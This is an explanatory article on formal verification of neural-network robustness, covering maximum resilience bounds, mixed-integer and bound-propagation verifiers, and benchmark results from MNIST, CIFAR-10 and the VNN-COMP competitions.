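# Verified robustness bounds for image classifiers and robot-control networks: the benchmark sets and what they show

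## What a resilience bound measures

A resilience bound measures how much a neural network's input can change before its decision may change. The network might label a photograph from its pixels or choose a robot's manoeuvre from distance readings. Researchers want such bounds because networks that do well on ordinary test data can still fail on slightly different inputs, whether the difference comes from sensor noise or deliberate alteration. Testing can find these failures but cannot rule them out, since even a small image can be disturbed in more ways than anyone could try. These bounds belong to the field of neural network verification, which treats a trained network as a fixed mathematical function and tries to prove statements about every input in a region at once.

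In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) tested several small cases, including a 24-by-24-pixel image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, which a small network classed as a 3. They asked whether any disturbance up to a given total, summed over all 576 pixels, could push "3" out of the network's two most probable answers. Their solver proved that none could at totals of 0.025 and 0.05, but found one that could at 0.075. Another case was a simulated agent that earns rewards for eating apples and penalties for eating poison. It steers by nine sensors, each of which reports distances to an apple, poison or a wall, so one reading consists of 27 numbers. For the reading they tested, no disturbance totalling 0.025 was enough, but one totalling 0.05 was.

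So the bound for the image is between 0.05 and 0.075, and the bound for the reading is between 0.025 and 0.05. Both bounds concern the top two answers. A bound for the stricter property that the top answer stays the same could be lower, because the top answer may change at a smaller disturbance.

### From input to decision

Most networks in this literature use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each, and passes the results through ReLUs. The last layer produces one score per class, and the highest score normally determines the decision.

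A toy network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes is small enough to check by hand:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- score of class A = h₁, and score of class B = h₂ + 0.6

For the input (0.7, 0.2), the first unit outputs 1.2 and the second outputs 0, so A wins by 1.2 to 0.6. As long as the first unit stays on and the second stays off, the network is a linear formula, and A leads by 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.6. The proof gets harder when a disturbance could switch a unit on or off, because each such unit can double the number of cases to cover, and real networks have hundreds or thousands of them.

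Classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, scores of −1, 2 and 3 become probabilities of 0.0132, 0.2654 and 0.7214. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so a proof about which class ranks first can use the scores directly. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores. In this example the top two scores differ by 1, so the top class is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the runner-up.

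### Measuring a disturbance

In the toy network, lowering x₁ by 0.24 and raising x₂ by 0.12 brings both scores to 0.6, a tie. The size of that disturbance depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The 1-norm adds up the absolute changes and gives 0.36. The 2-norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, and gives about 0.27. The infinity norm takes the largest absolute change and gives 0.24.

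The smallest disturbance that produces a tie also depends on the norm. In the 2-norm, it is the one just described. In the infinity norm, it moves both inputs by 0.2, and in the 1-norm, it lowers x₁ by 0.3 and leaves x₂ unchanged. The bound for the same network and input is therefore 0.3 in the 1-norm, 0.27 in the 2-norm and 0.2 in the infinity norm.

The three figures are close together with two inputs but far apart with 576. A disturbance that shifts every pixel of the MNIST image by 0.01 measures 0.01 in the infinity norm, 0.24 in the 2-norm and 5.76 in the 1-norm. The 1-norm bound of 0.05 that Cheng and colleagues proved therefore covers a shift of less than 0.0001 per pixel if all the pixels can change together. Later image benchmarks mostly use the infinity norm, often in multiples of 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Their figures cannot be compared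 with the 2017 figures without conversion.

### One input, all inputs, or a share of the test set

The bound for a single input, such as one image, is its pointwise radius. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the greatest lower bound on the distances from that input at which some input violates the stated property. The property holds for every input closer than that. The radius applies only to that one image, and another image of the same digit may have a much smaller radius.

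A network-wide bound holds for every input that the network classifies with a stated confidence. It is in effect the smallest pointwise radius among those inputs, which can be any grid of pixel values, including visual noise that no camera would record. The confidence condition excludes inputs near a border where two classes tie, such as the one between the 5s and the 0s, because their radius is almost zero. If they were included, a bound on changes to the top answer would be zero for any network that gives more than one answer.

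Cheng and colleagues exclude them with a confidence ratio, α. An input counts only if the chosen class is at least α times as probable as each of the others. An image with probability 0.35 for "5" and 0.34 for "0" is excluded at α = 1.1. The softmax example above would count at α = 2 but not at α = 3. With the ten classes of MNIST, α = 25 guarantees only that the top class has a probability of at least 25/34, or about 0.74, because each of the other nine classes can be up to 1/25 as probable as the top class. Cheng and colleagues write that α = 25 leaves only inputs whose top class has a probability above 0.95, which is right for two classes.

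Other definitions treat the border differently. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) gives the network an extra answer for inputs it cannot certify. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) fixes the disturbance and looks for the lowest confidence above which that disturbance cannot change the label of any input in a class.

A network-wide bound is closer to what an engineer would want than a pointwise radius, but it is much harder to compute because the original input and the disturbance both vary. The next section sets it out as an optimisation problem. Cheng and colleagues propose using the bound as a contract between a network and its sensors, in which the network tolerates errors up to the bound and the sensor designers must keep errors within it. A pointwise radius cannot serve this purpose because it applies to only one input, and nobody knows in advance which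 reading will arrive.

Most benchmarks fix a radius and check whether the network's decision on a given input stays the same for every disturbance up to that size, without requiring either figure. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, defines the task as showing that the true class outscores every other class throughout the region. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that are proven to stay correctly classified within the radius. An image counts the same whether its classification holds just beyond the radius or out to ten times the radius.

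Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier (the program that attempts the proof) and on its time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The infinity-norm radius was 2/255, and the time limit was 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

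| Network | Correct on undisturbed images | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The narrower network has clearly higher certified accuracy, but if every undecided image were safe, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the narrow one 72.62%. The figures therefore show that the wide network is harder to verify, but don't establish which network resists disturbance better.

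### From yes/no answers to a radius

Repeated yes/no questions about one input can locate its radius, because the regions nest. A proof at one radius covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample (a permitted input on which the decision changes) at one radius also rules out every larger one. Suppose the toy network's radius in the infinity norm, 0.2, is known only to lie between 0 and 0.5. A question at 0.25 yields a counterexample, so the radius is at most 0.25. Questions at 0.125 and 0.1875 yield proofs, and one at 0.21875 yields another counterexample. These four questions narrow the range to between 0.1875 and 0.21875, and five more would bring its width below 0.001.

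*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) finds the bound by binary search. It starts with the range 0 to 0.01 and moves it upwards as long as the verifier proves the upper end safe. It then halves the range a fixed number of times and reports the lower end, which is the cautious choice because that end has been proved safe. The search normally gives a range, not an exact value. *QVIP* (2022), a paper on networks with low-precision weights, notes that it can find the true maximum only if the candidate radii come from a fixed grid.

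Researchers also use this procedure to build benchmarks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses a similar search to pick a radius between 0 and 16/255 for each image, lowering it after a violation and raising it after a proof, so that the verification problems are not trivial. The share of proofs on such a set reflects the verifiers more than the networks.

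The discussion so far assumes that the verifier answers every query, but it can run out of time. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to determine the radius of each of 1,000 MNIST images to within 0.001 on a fully connected network. A standard search finished for 160 images before time ran out. Their improved method, which reuses information the verifier derived at larger radii, finished for 185. The other 815 images also have radii, but the improved method did not determine them to that precision.

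Verifiers tend to time out close to the radius they are being used to find. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of radii on three MNIST networks, with an hour for each question. Of 798 questions, 285 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample, 474 in a timeout and three in an error. Many of the timeouts were near the radius at which the answer flips. The overall share of timeouts deserves little weight, because the study deliberately added questions around the flip and used a general-purpose solver well short of the state of the art. Their location makes sense, though, because a rough estimate is enough for a proof far below the radius, and counterexamples are usually plentiful far above it. Neither shortcut works close to the radius, where a search needs answers to locate it.

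### Attacks, proofs and what a verifier promises

An attack searches for a counterexample rather than a proof. A common one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most reduces the correct class's lead and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. If an attack succeeds at a distance of 0.25, the radius is at most 0.25. If it fails, the radius may still be smaller, since the search may have missed a counterexample. A successful attack therefore gives an upper limit on the radius, while a proof gives a lower limit. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) also distinguishes certificates from statistical estimates such as the CLEVER score, which is quick to compute but guarantees nothing.

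Verifiers usually also run attacks, because an attack can quickly disprove a false property by finding a counterexample. The solver Bosman and colleagues used has no built-in attack, and they suspect this is why most of the queries they expected to produce a counterexample timed out.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if it would settle every question given enough time. Two tools from the 2026 competition show how each promise can be absent. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports the property as holding if the range it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes guaranteed outer limits on the outputs. If those limits exclude a violation, the property holds. If they are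 too loose, SuperSimple reports "unknown" however long it may run, which makes it incomplete but, in design at least, sound. (Whether the code of any tool lives up to its design is a separate matter.)

Completeness does not limit how long verification can take. Deciding the yes/no question for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time needed by every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. *SoK* judged complete verification feasible for simple tasks and simple networks, with aircraft control as its example.

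### The verification competition

Much of the evidence on what verifiers can do comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, other researchers submit tools, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each benchmark is made up of instances, and each instance has a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits for one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, which allows, for example, six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes each.

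The tools can be compared because they read the same file formats. The network comes as an ONNX file, a standard format for trained models, and the property as a VNN-LIB file, which describes what would count as a counterexample. "Unsat" therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property holds, while "sat" means that the tool has found a counterexample. A tool can also leave the instance undecided by running out of time, crashing or reporting "unknown".

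A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for an undecided instance, and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right.

The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, leaving about 6% undecided. SuperSimple, which its developer entered as a deliberately simple baseline, used a basic attack to find 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% of the winner's count, but produced only 544 proofs, about 27% of the winner's. Part of the gap is because SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks and the winner in 24.

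## How a maximum resilience bound is computed

Cheng and colleagues compute a bound for each class and take the smallest as the bound for the whole network. For a class m, they choose a confidence ratio α of at least 1 and a rank k between 1 and the number of classes minus one. An input qualifies if m meets that ratio. The class bound, Φ_m, is the largest number such that any disturbance to a qualifying input with a 1-norm below Φ_m leaves at most k − 1 other classes at least as probable as m.

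With k = 1, class m must remain the top answer. Cheng and colleagues use k = 2 in their experiments, so their bounds guarantee only that m stays in the top two. For example, a disturbance well below Φ_5 could turn an image confidently classified as "5" into one to which the network assigns probability 0.6 for "0" and 0.3 for "5". The bound would still hold, because only one class has overtaken "5".

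A higher k helps at α = 1, because the bound is then zero only if there is a three-way tie. But any α above 1 excludes ties, so k = 1 would also have worked, and it is closer to what most users of a classifier want to know.

### The optimisation problem

Seen from the other side, Φ_m is the size of the smallest disturbance that lets k other classes catch up with m, starting from any qualifying input. Cheng and colleagues write this search as a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver chooses both the original input a and the disturbance ε. With sᵢ for the score of class i before softmax, the program is:

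- Minimise e₁ + e₂ + … + e_d, where d is the number of inputs.
- For every input j: eⱼ ≥ εⱼ and eⱼ ≥ −εⱼ.
- For every class i other than m: s_m(a) ≥ sᵢ(a) + ln α.
- For every class i other than m: sᵢ(a + ε) ≥ s_m(a + ε) − M(1 − cᵢ), where cᵢ is 0 or 1.
- The cᵢ add up to at least k.
- The scores obey the network's own equations, once for a and once for a + ε.

The second line handles the absolute values, which are not linear. Minimising the sum lowers each eⱼ until it equals |εⱼ|.

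The third line is the confidence condition, which requires one class to be at least α times as probable as another. A linear program cannot express the exponentials in softmax, but this condition is exactly equivalent to a gap of at least ln α between the two classes' scores, which a linear program can express. For α = 25, the required gap is about 3.22.

The cᵢ select the classes that catch up with m. If cᵢ is 1, class i must score at least as high as m on the disturbed input. If cᵢ is 0, the large constant M makes this constraint too weak to have any effect. With ten digits and k = 2, 36 pairs of classes could catch up, and one program covers them all.

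Most of the computation comes from the last line. The program contains two copies of the network with the same weights, and each copy needs its own on/off variables, because a ReLU may be on for the original input and off for the disturbed one. A network with 200 ReLUs can need 400 such variables. For a single image, a is a constant and the program doesn't need the first copy.

### Encoding a ReLU

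Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and y its output, so that y = max(0, z). The encoding adds a variable b, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and a constant M at least as large as any value z can take in either direction:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- z ≤ Mb and z ≥ −M(1 − b)
- y ≤ z + M(1 − b) and y ≤ Mb

Setting b = 1 forces z to be at least 0 and y to equal z, while setting b = 0 forces z to be at most 0 and y to equal 0. In each case the other inequalities hold automatically because M is so large, which is why the encoding is called "big-M". Max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values, have a similar encoding. Cheng and colleagues approximate arctangent units with a quadratic formula whose error is below 0.0038. The computed bound can then be too low, which is safe, but not too high.

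Any large enough M gives the right answer, but the size of M affects how long the solver takes. A MIP solver starts by dropping the whole-number requirement and letting every b take any value between 0 and 1. This linear relaxation is much easier to solve, and because it allows every solution of the original problem and more, its minimum is a guaranteed lower limit on Φ_m. The solver then picks one b, creates one subproblem with b = 0 and another with b = 1, and relaxes each, a method called branch and bound. It discards a subproblem that has no solution, or whose lower limit is no smaller than a disturbance it has already found. A large M loosens the relaxation, which weakens the lower limits and leads to more branching.

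To keep M small, Cheng and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network layer by layer. For a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ with both inputs between 0 and 1, the lowest possible sum is −1 and the highest is 2, so M = 2 is enough. If a unit's range lies entirely on one side of zero, the unit is stable, meaning it is always on or always off, and it needs no b. The other units, called unstable neurons, each need one.

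### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, a₁ and a₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs, h₁ = max(0, a₁ − a₂) and h₂ = max(0, a₂ − a₁). The ReLU outputs are the scores of classes 1 and 2. Let α = 1.5 and k = 1.

The two units are never both active, so h₁ − h₂ always equals a₁ − a₂. An input qualifies for class 1 if a₁ exceeds a₂ by at least ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The two classes have equal scores when a₁ equals a₂. A disturbance can close the gap between a₁ and a₂ only if its 1-norm is at least the size of the gap, so Φ₁ is about 0.405. By symmetry, Φ₂ and the bound for the network have the same value.

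The point (0.9, 0.2) has a radius of 0.7 because its gap is 0.7. The network-wide bound is lower because it has to cover qualifying inputs much closer to the border, such as (0.5, 0.095). Here the bound equals ln α for α up to e (about 2.72), above which no input qualifies. Real networks don't follow such a simple formula, but a network-wide bound always depends on the choice of α as well as on the network.

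A solver cannot use this shortcut and has to work from the constraints. Interval arithmetic puts both sums between −1 and 1, so M = 1. The relaxation then gives a bound of 0, which is useless. This happens because of inputs such as (0.5, 0.5) with no disturbance. Both sums are 0 for this input, but with b = 0.5 the constraints let h₁ be anything up to 0.5. In the first copy of the network, the solver sets h₁ to 0.5 and h₂ to 0, which looks like a confident classification as class 1. In the second copy it sets both to 0, which is a tie.

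Branching repairs this in two steps. First the solver splits on h₁ in the first copy:

- If h₁ is off, class 1 has a score of 0 and cannot lead, so this case has no solution.
- If h₁ is on, it equals a₁ − a₂, which must therefore be at least 0.405. The second copy is still relaxed, and there h₂ can falsely reach a tie once the disturbed gap is down to 1/3. The bound rises to 0.405 − 0.333, or about 0.072.

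Next it splits on h₂ in the second copy. If h₂ is off, a tie requires h₁ to be 0 as well, so the disturbed inputs must be equal. If h₂ is on, a₂ must be at least as large as a₁. Either way the disturbance has to close the whole gap, and the bound is 0.405.

The solver finished after three cases, although four on/off variables allow 16 combinations. Splitting on h₁ in the second copy instead would have left one case at 0.072, and that case would have needed another split. The looser constant M = 10 is also valid, but with it the bound would still have been 0 after the first split.

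### The 2017 heuristics

Cheng and colleagues add three heuristics to speed up the search. The first finds smaller values of M than interval arithmetic does, because interval arithmetic treats the units in a layer as independent, and they rarely are. If another unit in the example computed h₁ + h₂, interval arithmetic would give it a range of 0 to 2, though the sum never exceeds 1. The heuristic maximises each unit's value by solving a small MIP that covers only the layers just before that unit. These MIPs don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. Cheng and colleagues accept a result only if the solver has finished that MIP.

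The second heuristic is to branch on the earliest layers first. Units in the first hidden layer depend only on the input, and fixing them narrows the range of values every later unit can take.

The third gives the solver a first solution, found by taking any one qualifying input and computing the smallest disturbance for that input alone. In the worked example, this could be the point (0.9, 0.2) with its radius of 0.7. The network-wide bound can then be no more than 0.7, and the solver can discard every subproblem whose lower limit is at least 0.7. Cheng and colleagues also require the signed sum of the εⱼ to stay within plus or minus the starting value. That constraint is valid but weak, because increases and decreases cancel out in the sum.

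With the first two heuristics, some hard single-image problems could be solved within the one-hour limit, but several easy ones took longer. To compute network-wide bounds in their harder cases, Cheng and colleagues sometimes also had to set α close to the highest value the network can reach. This leaves far fewer inputs to search, but the resulting bound covers only the network's most confident decisions.

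### Tighter encodings

The 2017 encoding uses the same M to limit a unit's sum in both directions, which makes the relaxation looser than necessary. For example, if the sum lies between −1 and 10, then M = 10. At a sum of −1 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 4.5. With separate limits of −1 and 10, it allows only 0.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared separate limits with a single M on an MNIST network with an infinity-norm radius of 0.1. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image with separate limits and 4,598 seconds with a single M. Nearly all of the extra time went into computing the ranges, though the final solve also slowed from 0.08 to 133 seconds. They had no access to Cheng and colleagues' code, so the comparison shows the effect of removing one feature from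 their own program, not the difference in speed between the two programs.

Tjeng and colleagues also compute ranges in stages, starting with interval arithmetic and using slower linear programs only for units whose sign is still undetermined. They compute the ranges for the small region around the image, not for all possible images. On the same network, this left an average of 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs unstable. The ranges for a network-wide bound cannot be narrowed in the same way, because the original input may lie anywhere in the input space.

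Even with the best possible limits on each sum, the relaxation remains loose. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 from inputs between 0 and 1. At the input (1, 0), the sum is −0.5 and the output should be 0, but the relaxation allows 0.25 because it uses only the sum, not the individual inputs. For a unit that adds n inputs, each between −γ and γ, the error can reach nγ/2, which is 2.88 for 576 pixels and γ = 0.01.

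Anderson and colleagues derive the tightest relaxation for a single ReLU. It needs an enormous number of constraints, but the solver can add only those that its current solution violates. On a small MNIST network, this method was about seven times as fast as plain big-M, which failed to finish within 30 minutes on 79 of 100 questions.

### Linear bound propagation

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, mostly uses a different method. It fixes a region of inputs and computes a guaranteed lower bound on how far the correct class's score exceeds a rival's within that region. If the bound is above zero, no input in the region can be classified as that rival. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the core of the method.

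Consider one ReLU, h = max(0, z), whose sum z = a₁ − a₂ lies between −1 and 1. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises. Bound propagation encloses this bent graph between two straight lines:

- The upper line runs from the point (−1, 0) to the point (1, 1), so h ≤ (z + 1)/2.
- The lower line passes through the origin with a slope s, so h ≥ sz. Any s between 0 and 1 is valid.

(The α in the verifier's name stands for this slope, not the confidence ratio.) For a general range from l to u, the upper line is h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

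Suppose now that the correct class leads by h − 0.5z + 0.2, where the −0.5z comes through other units that are always on. The lead is never below 0.2, and the verifier must prove that it stays positive. Replacing h with its lower line gives (s − 0.5)z + 0.2. With s = 0 or s = 1, this can fall to −0.3, so the proof fails. With s = 0.5, the z terms cancel and the lower limit is 0.2, which completes the proof. The verifier finds good slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step adjustment like the one used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop at any time without risking a false proof.

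In a full network, the verifier starts from the lead at the output and works backwards. At each layer it replaces every unstable ReLU with a line, using the lower line if the unit adds to the lead and the upper line if it subtracts from it. At the input, the lower bound on the lead is a linear function of the pixels, so the verifier can compute its minimum over the region without a solver. In the infinity norm, the minimum is the function's value at the original image minus the radius times the sum of the absolute coefficients. In the 1-norm, the largest absolute coefficient replaces the sum.

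All of this is matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast and for many subproblems at once. The linear-programming solvers inside a conventional MIP solver are hard to run on GPUs in this way.

### Splitting units

With one ReLU and a well-chosen slope, the lower limit on the lead in the example was exact. The limit can become loose when several units interact. For example, if h₁ and h₂ are as in the worked example and the lead is h₁ − h₂ − (a₁ − a₂) + 0.3, the lead is 0.3 everywhere, because h₁ − h₂ always equals a₁ − a₂. But the method encloses each unit separately. At a₁ = a₂ it allows h₁ to be 0 while h₂ is 0.5, so the best lower limit it can give is −0.2.

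The verifier therefore needs branch and bound too. It splits each unstable unit into an on case and an off case, as a MIP solver does, and computes a new limit for each resulting case. Splitting both units here gives four cases. In the two cases where one unit is on and the other is off, the lead simplifies to 0.3, so the proof is immediate.

The other two cases are harder. If both units are on, the lead becomes a₁ − a₂ + 0.3. This case can occur only where a₁ = a₂, so the lead is still 0.3. But plain bound propagation minimises over the whole square of inputs, including points outside the case, and gives −0.7. With no units left to split, it could not improve that limit. Wang and colleagues fix this with multipliers, the β in the name. If β isn't negative, subtracting β(a₁ − a₂) from the lead cannot raise it wherever a₁ − a₂ is at least 0, so the result is still a valid lower limit. With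 β = 1, the variable part cancels and the limit is 0.3. The case with both units off works the same way with the sign reversed.

Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these multipliers is complete. They also show that the method gives the same limit as a linear-programming solver when it uses the best slopes and multipliers and both use the same ranges for the units. It can give a better limit than the solver because it can improve the ranges during the search, while the linear program keeps them fixed.

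Which unit is split matters here, as it did in the worked example. The 2017 heuristic splits units in a fixed order, from early layers to late ones. Later verifiers estimate how much each split would raise the limit. When Wang and colleagues replaced a quick estimate with one that tries out the most promising splits, the average time on one CIFAR-10 network fell from 226 to 118 seconds.

### Gains and losses against a MIP

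*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists results for several methods on that network, with 100 questions and a limit of one hour per question. A timeout counts as 3,600 seconds.

| Method | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR: branch and bound with a linear-programming solver | 2,367.8 s | 1,021 | 36% |
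| β-CROWN: branch and bound with linear bound propagation | 118.2 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| α-CROWN+MIP: a MIP solver given tight ranges | 335.5 s | 8,523 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN: bound propagation with cuts from a MIP solver | 4.1 s | 2,581 | 0% |

Bound propagation is faster but needs more branches. β-CROWN processed about 200 times as many branches as BaBSR in a twentieth of the time, though the BaBSR figures come from an earlier paper, so the hardware may account for some of the difference. In the third row, the MIP solver took almost three times as long as β-CROWN but needed only about a twenty-fourth as many branches.

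Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in branches to cutting planes, or cuts, which are extra linear constraints that every real solution satisfies but some false solutions of the relaxation do not. In the example with two units, the cut h₂ ≤ h₁ − (a₁ − a₂) holds for every input, and adding it raises the limit from −0.2 to 0.3 without any splitting. MIP solvers routinely search for cuts, even between units in different layers, and sometimes reach an answer before branching. Earlier versions of bound propagation had no general way to use cuts.

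The MIP solver's advantage depends on the network. On the oval21 benchmark, α-CROWN+MIP proved 15 of 30 properties of CIFAR-10 networks, while the best tools in the 2021 competition proved 11. On 72 properties of residual networks, it proved 46, fewer than the 58 α,β-CROWN had proved. GCP-CROWN combines the two approaches by running a MIP solver on CPUs to find cuts while the GPU handles the branches.

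This combination stops helping when the network is too large for the MIP solver to find useful cuts in time. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) tested it on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. The verifier verified 119 CIFAR-100 questions with or without the MIP solver's cuts, and 134 TinyImageNet questions with them compared with 135 without.

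Zhou and colleagues instead derive cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with units 1 and 3 both off. Any remaining counterexample must then have at least one of them on, which is a linear constraint on their on/off variables. This constraint adds nothing in the same search tree, because every other branch already has one of the two on. The method therefore tries to drop some of the conditions and repeats the proof. If the proof still holds with only unit 3 required to be off, the verifier can require unit 3 to be on everywhere else, which may remove large parts of the tree. This modestly raised the totals to 125 and 140, out of at most 168 and 157 questions that could still be proved after attacks had ruled out the rest.

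Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, still uses a MIP solver for smaller networks, with ranges computed by its own bound propagation.

The two approaches also compute different things. The 2017 program minimises the disturbance and lets the original input vary, so its result is Φ_m. If the solver is stopped early, it still gives a proven lower limit on Φ_m. The experiments with β-CROWN and its successors instead check a yes/no property of one image at a fixed radius. A network-wide bound would need a formulation with two linked copies of the network. Until 2026, the competition's property format could express a statement about two applications of the same network only if someone first merged them into one file. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows several networks in one property.

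## Handwritten digits

Cheng and colleagues define their bound, Φ_m, for a whole network, but they report it only for the robot and highway networks, which have at most 60 inputs and 70 hidden units. For the MNIST digits, they ran a simpler test on one image at a time, checking whether a disturbance of size δ could push the image's class out of the top two. Even then, their solver reached its time limit on some images.

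### Single images in 2017

The networks took 24-by-24 images (576 pixels) as input, whereas later MNIST benchmarks use 28-by-28 images (784 pixels). One network had two hidden layers of 50 units and the other had four. Cheng and colleagues solved each problem with CPLEX, a commercial MIP solver, using 12 threads on a rented 16-processor machine and a one-hour limit.

They ran each question with three encodings. The first used M = 10,000 for every unit, the second took M from interval arithmetic, and the third added the first two heuristics, which compute tighter ranges with small MIPs and branch on early layers first. These are eight of the 20 MNIST questions:

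| Hidden units, class of image | δ | Answer | M = 10,000 | Interval arithmetic | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, "0" | 0.075 | proof | 478 s | 187 s | 35 s |
| 100, "0" | 0.1 | proof | timeout | timeout | 2,016 s |
| 100, "1" | 0.025 | proof | 517 s | 764 s | 41 s |
| 100, "1" | 0.05 | counterexample | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 328 s |
| 200, "0" | 0.05 | proof | timeout | timeout | 66 s |
| 200, "1" | 0.05 | counterexample | timeout | 261 s | 3,198 s |
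| 200, "2" | 0.05 | undecided | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| 200, "3" | 0.025 | counterexample | 2.7 s | 2.7 s | 46 s |

The solver settled all ten questions about the smaller network and eight of the ten about the larger one when it used the heuristics. With interval arithmetic alone, it settled nine questions about the smaller network and four about the larger one.

The heuristics helped with hard proofs but slowed the search for counterexamples. All six questions that ended in a counterexample took longer with them than with interval arithmetic alone. Some of the extra time is fixed overhead, since the solver has to work through the small MIPs before it starts on the main one, and no run with the heuristics finished in under 16 seconds. But that overhead can't explain a run of 328 seconds on a network where other runs took 17 seconds in total. The fixed branching order probably also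 steered the solver away from a counterexample it would otherwise have found immediately.

Interval arithmetic by itself helped little. The plain encoding took more than 100 seconds, without timing out, on five questions. Adding interval arithmetic sped up one of them and slowed the other four. It also allowed one question that had timed out to finish. Cheng and colleagues claim a speed-up of about two orders of magnitude for their heuristic encodings. The largest speed-up confirmed by their table is about 66-fold, from more than an hour to 54 seconds, though the true figure may be higher because the slower run stopped at the time limit.

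It isn't entirely clear what δ measures. Cheng and colleagues define disturbances by their 1-norm, so δ is most naturally read as a total over all pixels. But they don't repeat this definition for the table, and the values are very small for a total. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a total of 0.075 is enough to change one pixel by 7.5% of its range. It would be odd if that moved a clearly written 3 out of the top two. If δ is instead a limit on each pixel, the same value would allow a total of 43.2, and the results would look much less surprising. The table is therefore better evidence about solving times than about how robust the networks were.

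The same doubt affects their experiment with parallel computing, which used a disturbance of "ε = 0.01", although they otherwise use ε for the changes to individual inputs. They timed single-image questions on the 200-unit network with 8, 16, 24, 32 and 64 threads. The text mentions ten test inputs, but the chart's caption mentions five. Adding threads reduced the running time a lot up to 32 threads, especially on the slowest images, but going from 32 to 64 gave no further speedup.

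Cheng and colleagues suspect that the problem had become too simple to benefit from more threads, and they report that the gains lasted longer for a network with 400 hidden units and for network-wide bounds. This is plausible, because branch and bound can keep 64 threads busy only if it has enough open subproblems. Even with perfect parallelism, a 32-fold speed-up would let the solver handle only five more unstable units in the same time if each one doubled the work, as it can in the worst case.

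### Every test image at a radius of 0.1

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine exactly how many MNIST test images a network can get wrong when disturbances up to a given size are allowed. Their network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and 4,804 ReLUs, and its training had penalised large worst-case errors. At an infinity-norm radius of 0.1, their solver found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

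Before this, an attack had succeeded on 4.11% of the images, and the best proof method guaranteed an error of at most 5.82%. That left 171 of the 10,000 images undecided.

The 4.38% includes the 1.89% of test images that the network misclassifies with no disturbance. The network classifies the other 2.49% correctly when they are undisturbed, but a disturbance can make it misclassify them.

Much of the solver's speed comes from two features described in the previous section: separate upper and lower limits for each ReLU, and ranges computed only for the neighbourhood of the image. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the ranges for all possible images instead, the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds and the average number of branches rose from about 2 to 650. The 58 seconds don't include a one-time hour spent computing the ranges.

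The solver also saves work by ruling out digits early. If the highest possible score for "7" is below the lowest possible score for another digit, "7" cannot have the top score, so the solver leaves it out of the main search. On this network the solver eliminated 6.6 of the ten digits on average, and it needed no branching for more than 95% of the images.

Other MNIST networks were harder to verify. The last column gives lower and upper bounds on the error at radius 0.1, or a single figure if the solver reached a definite result for every image.

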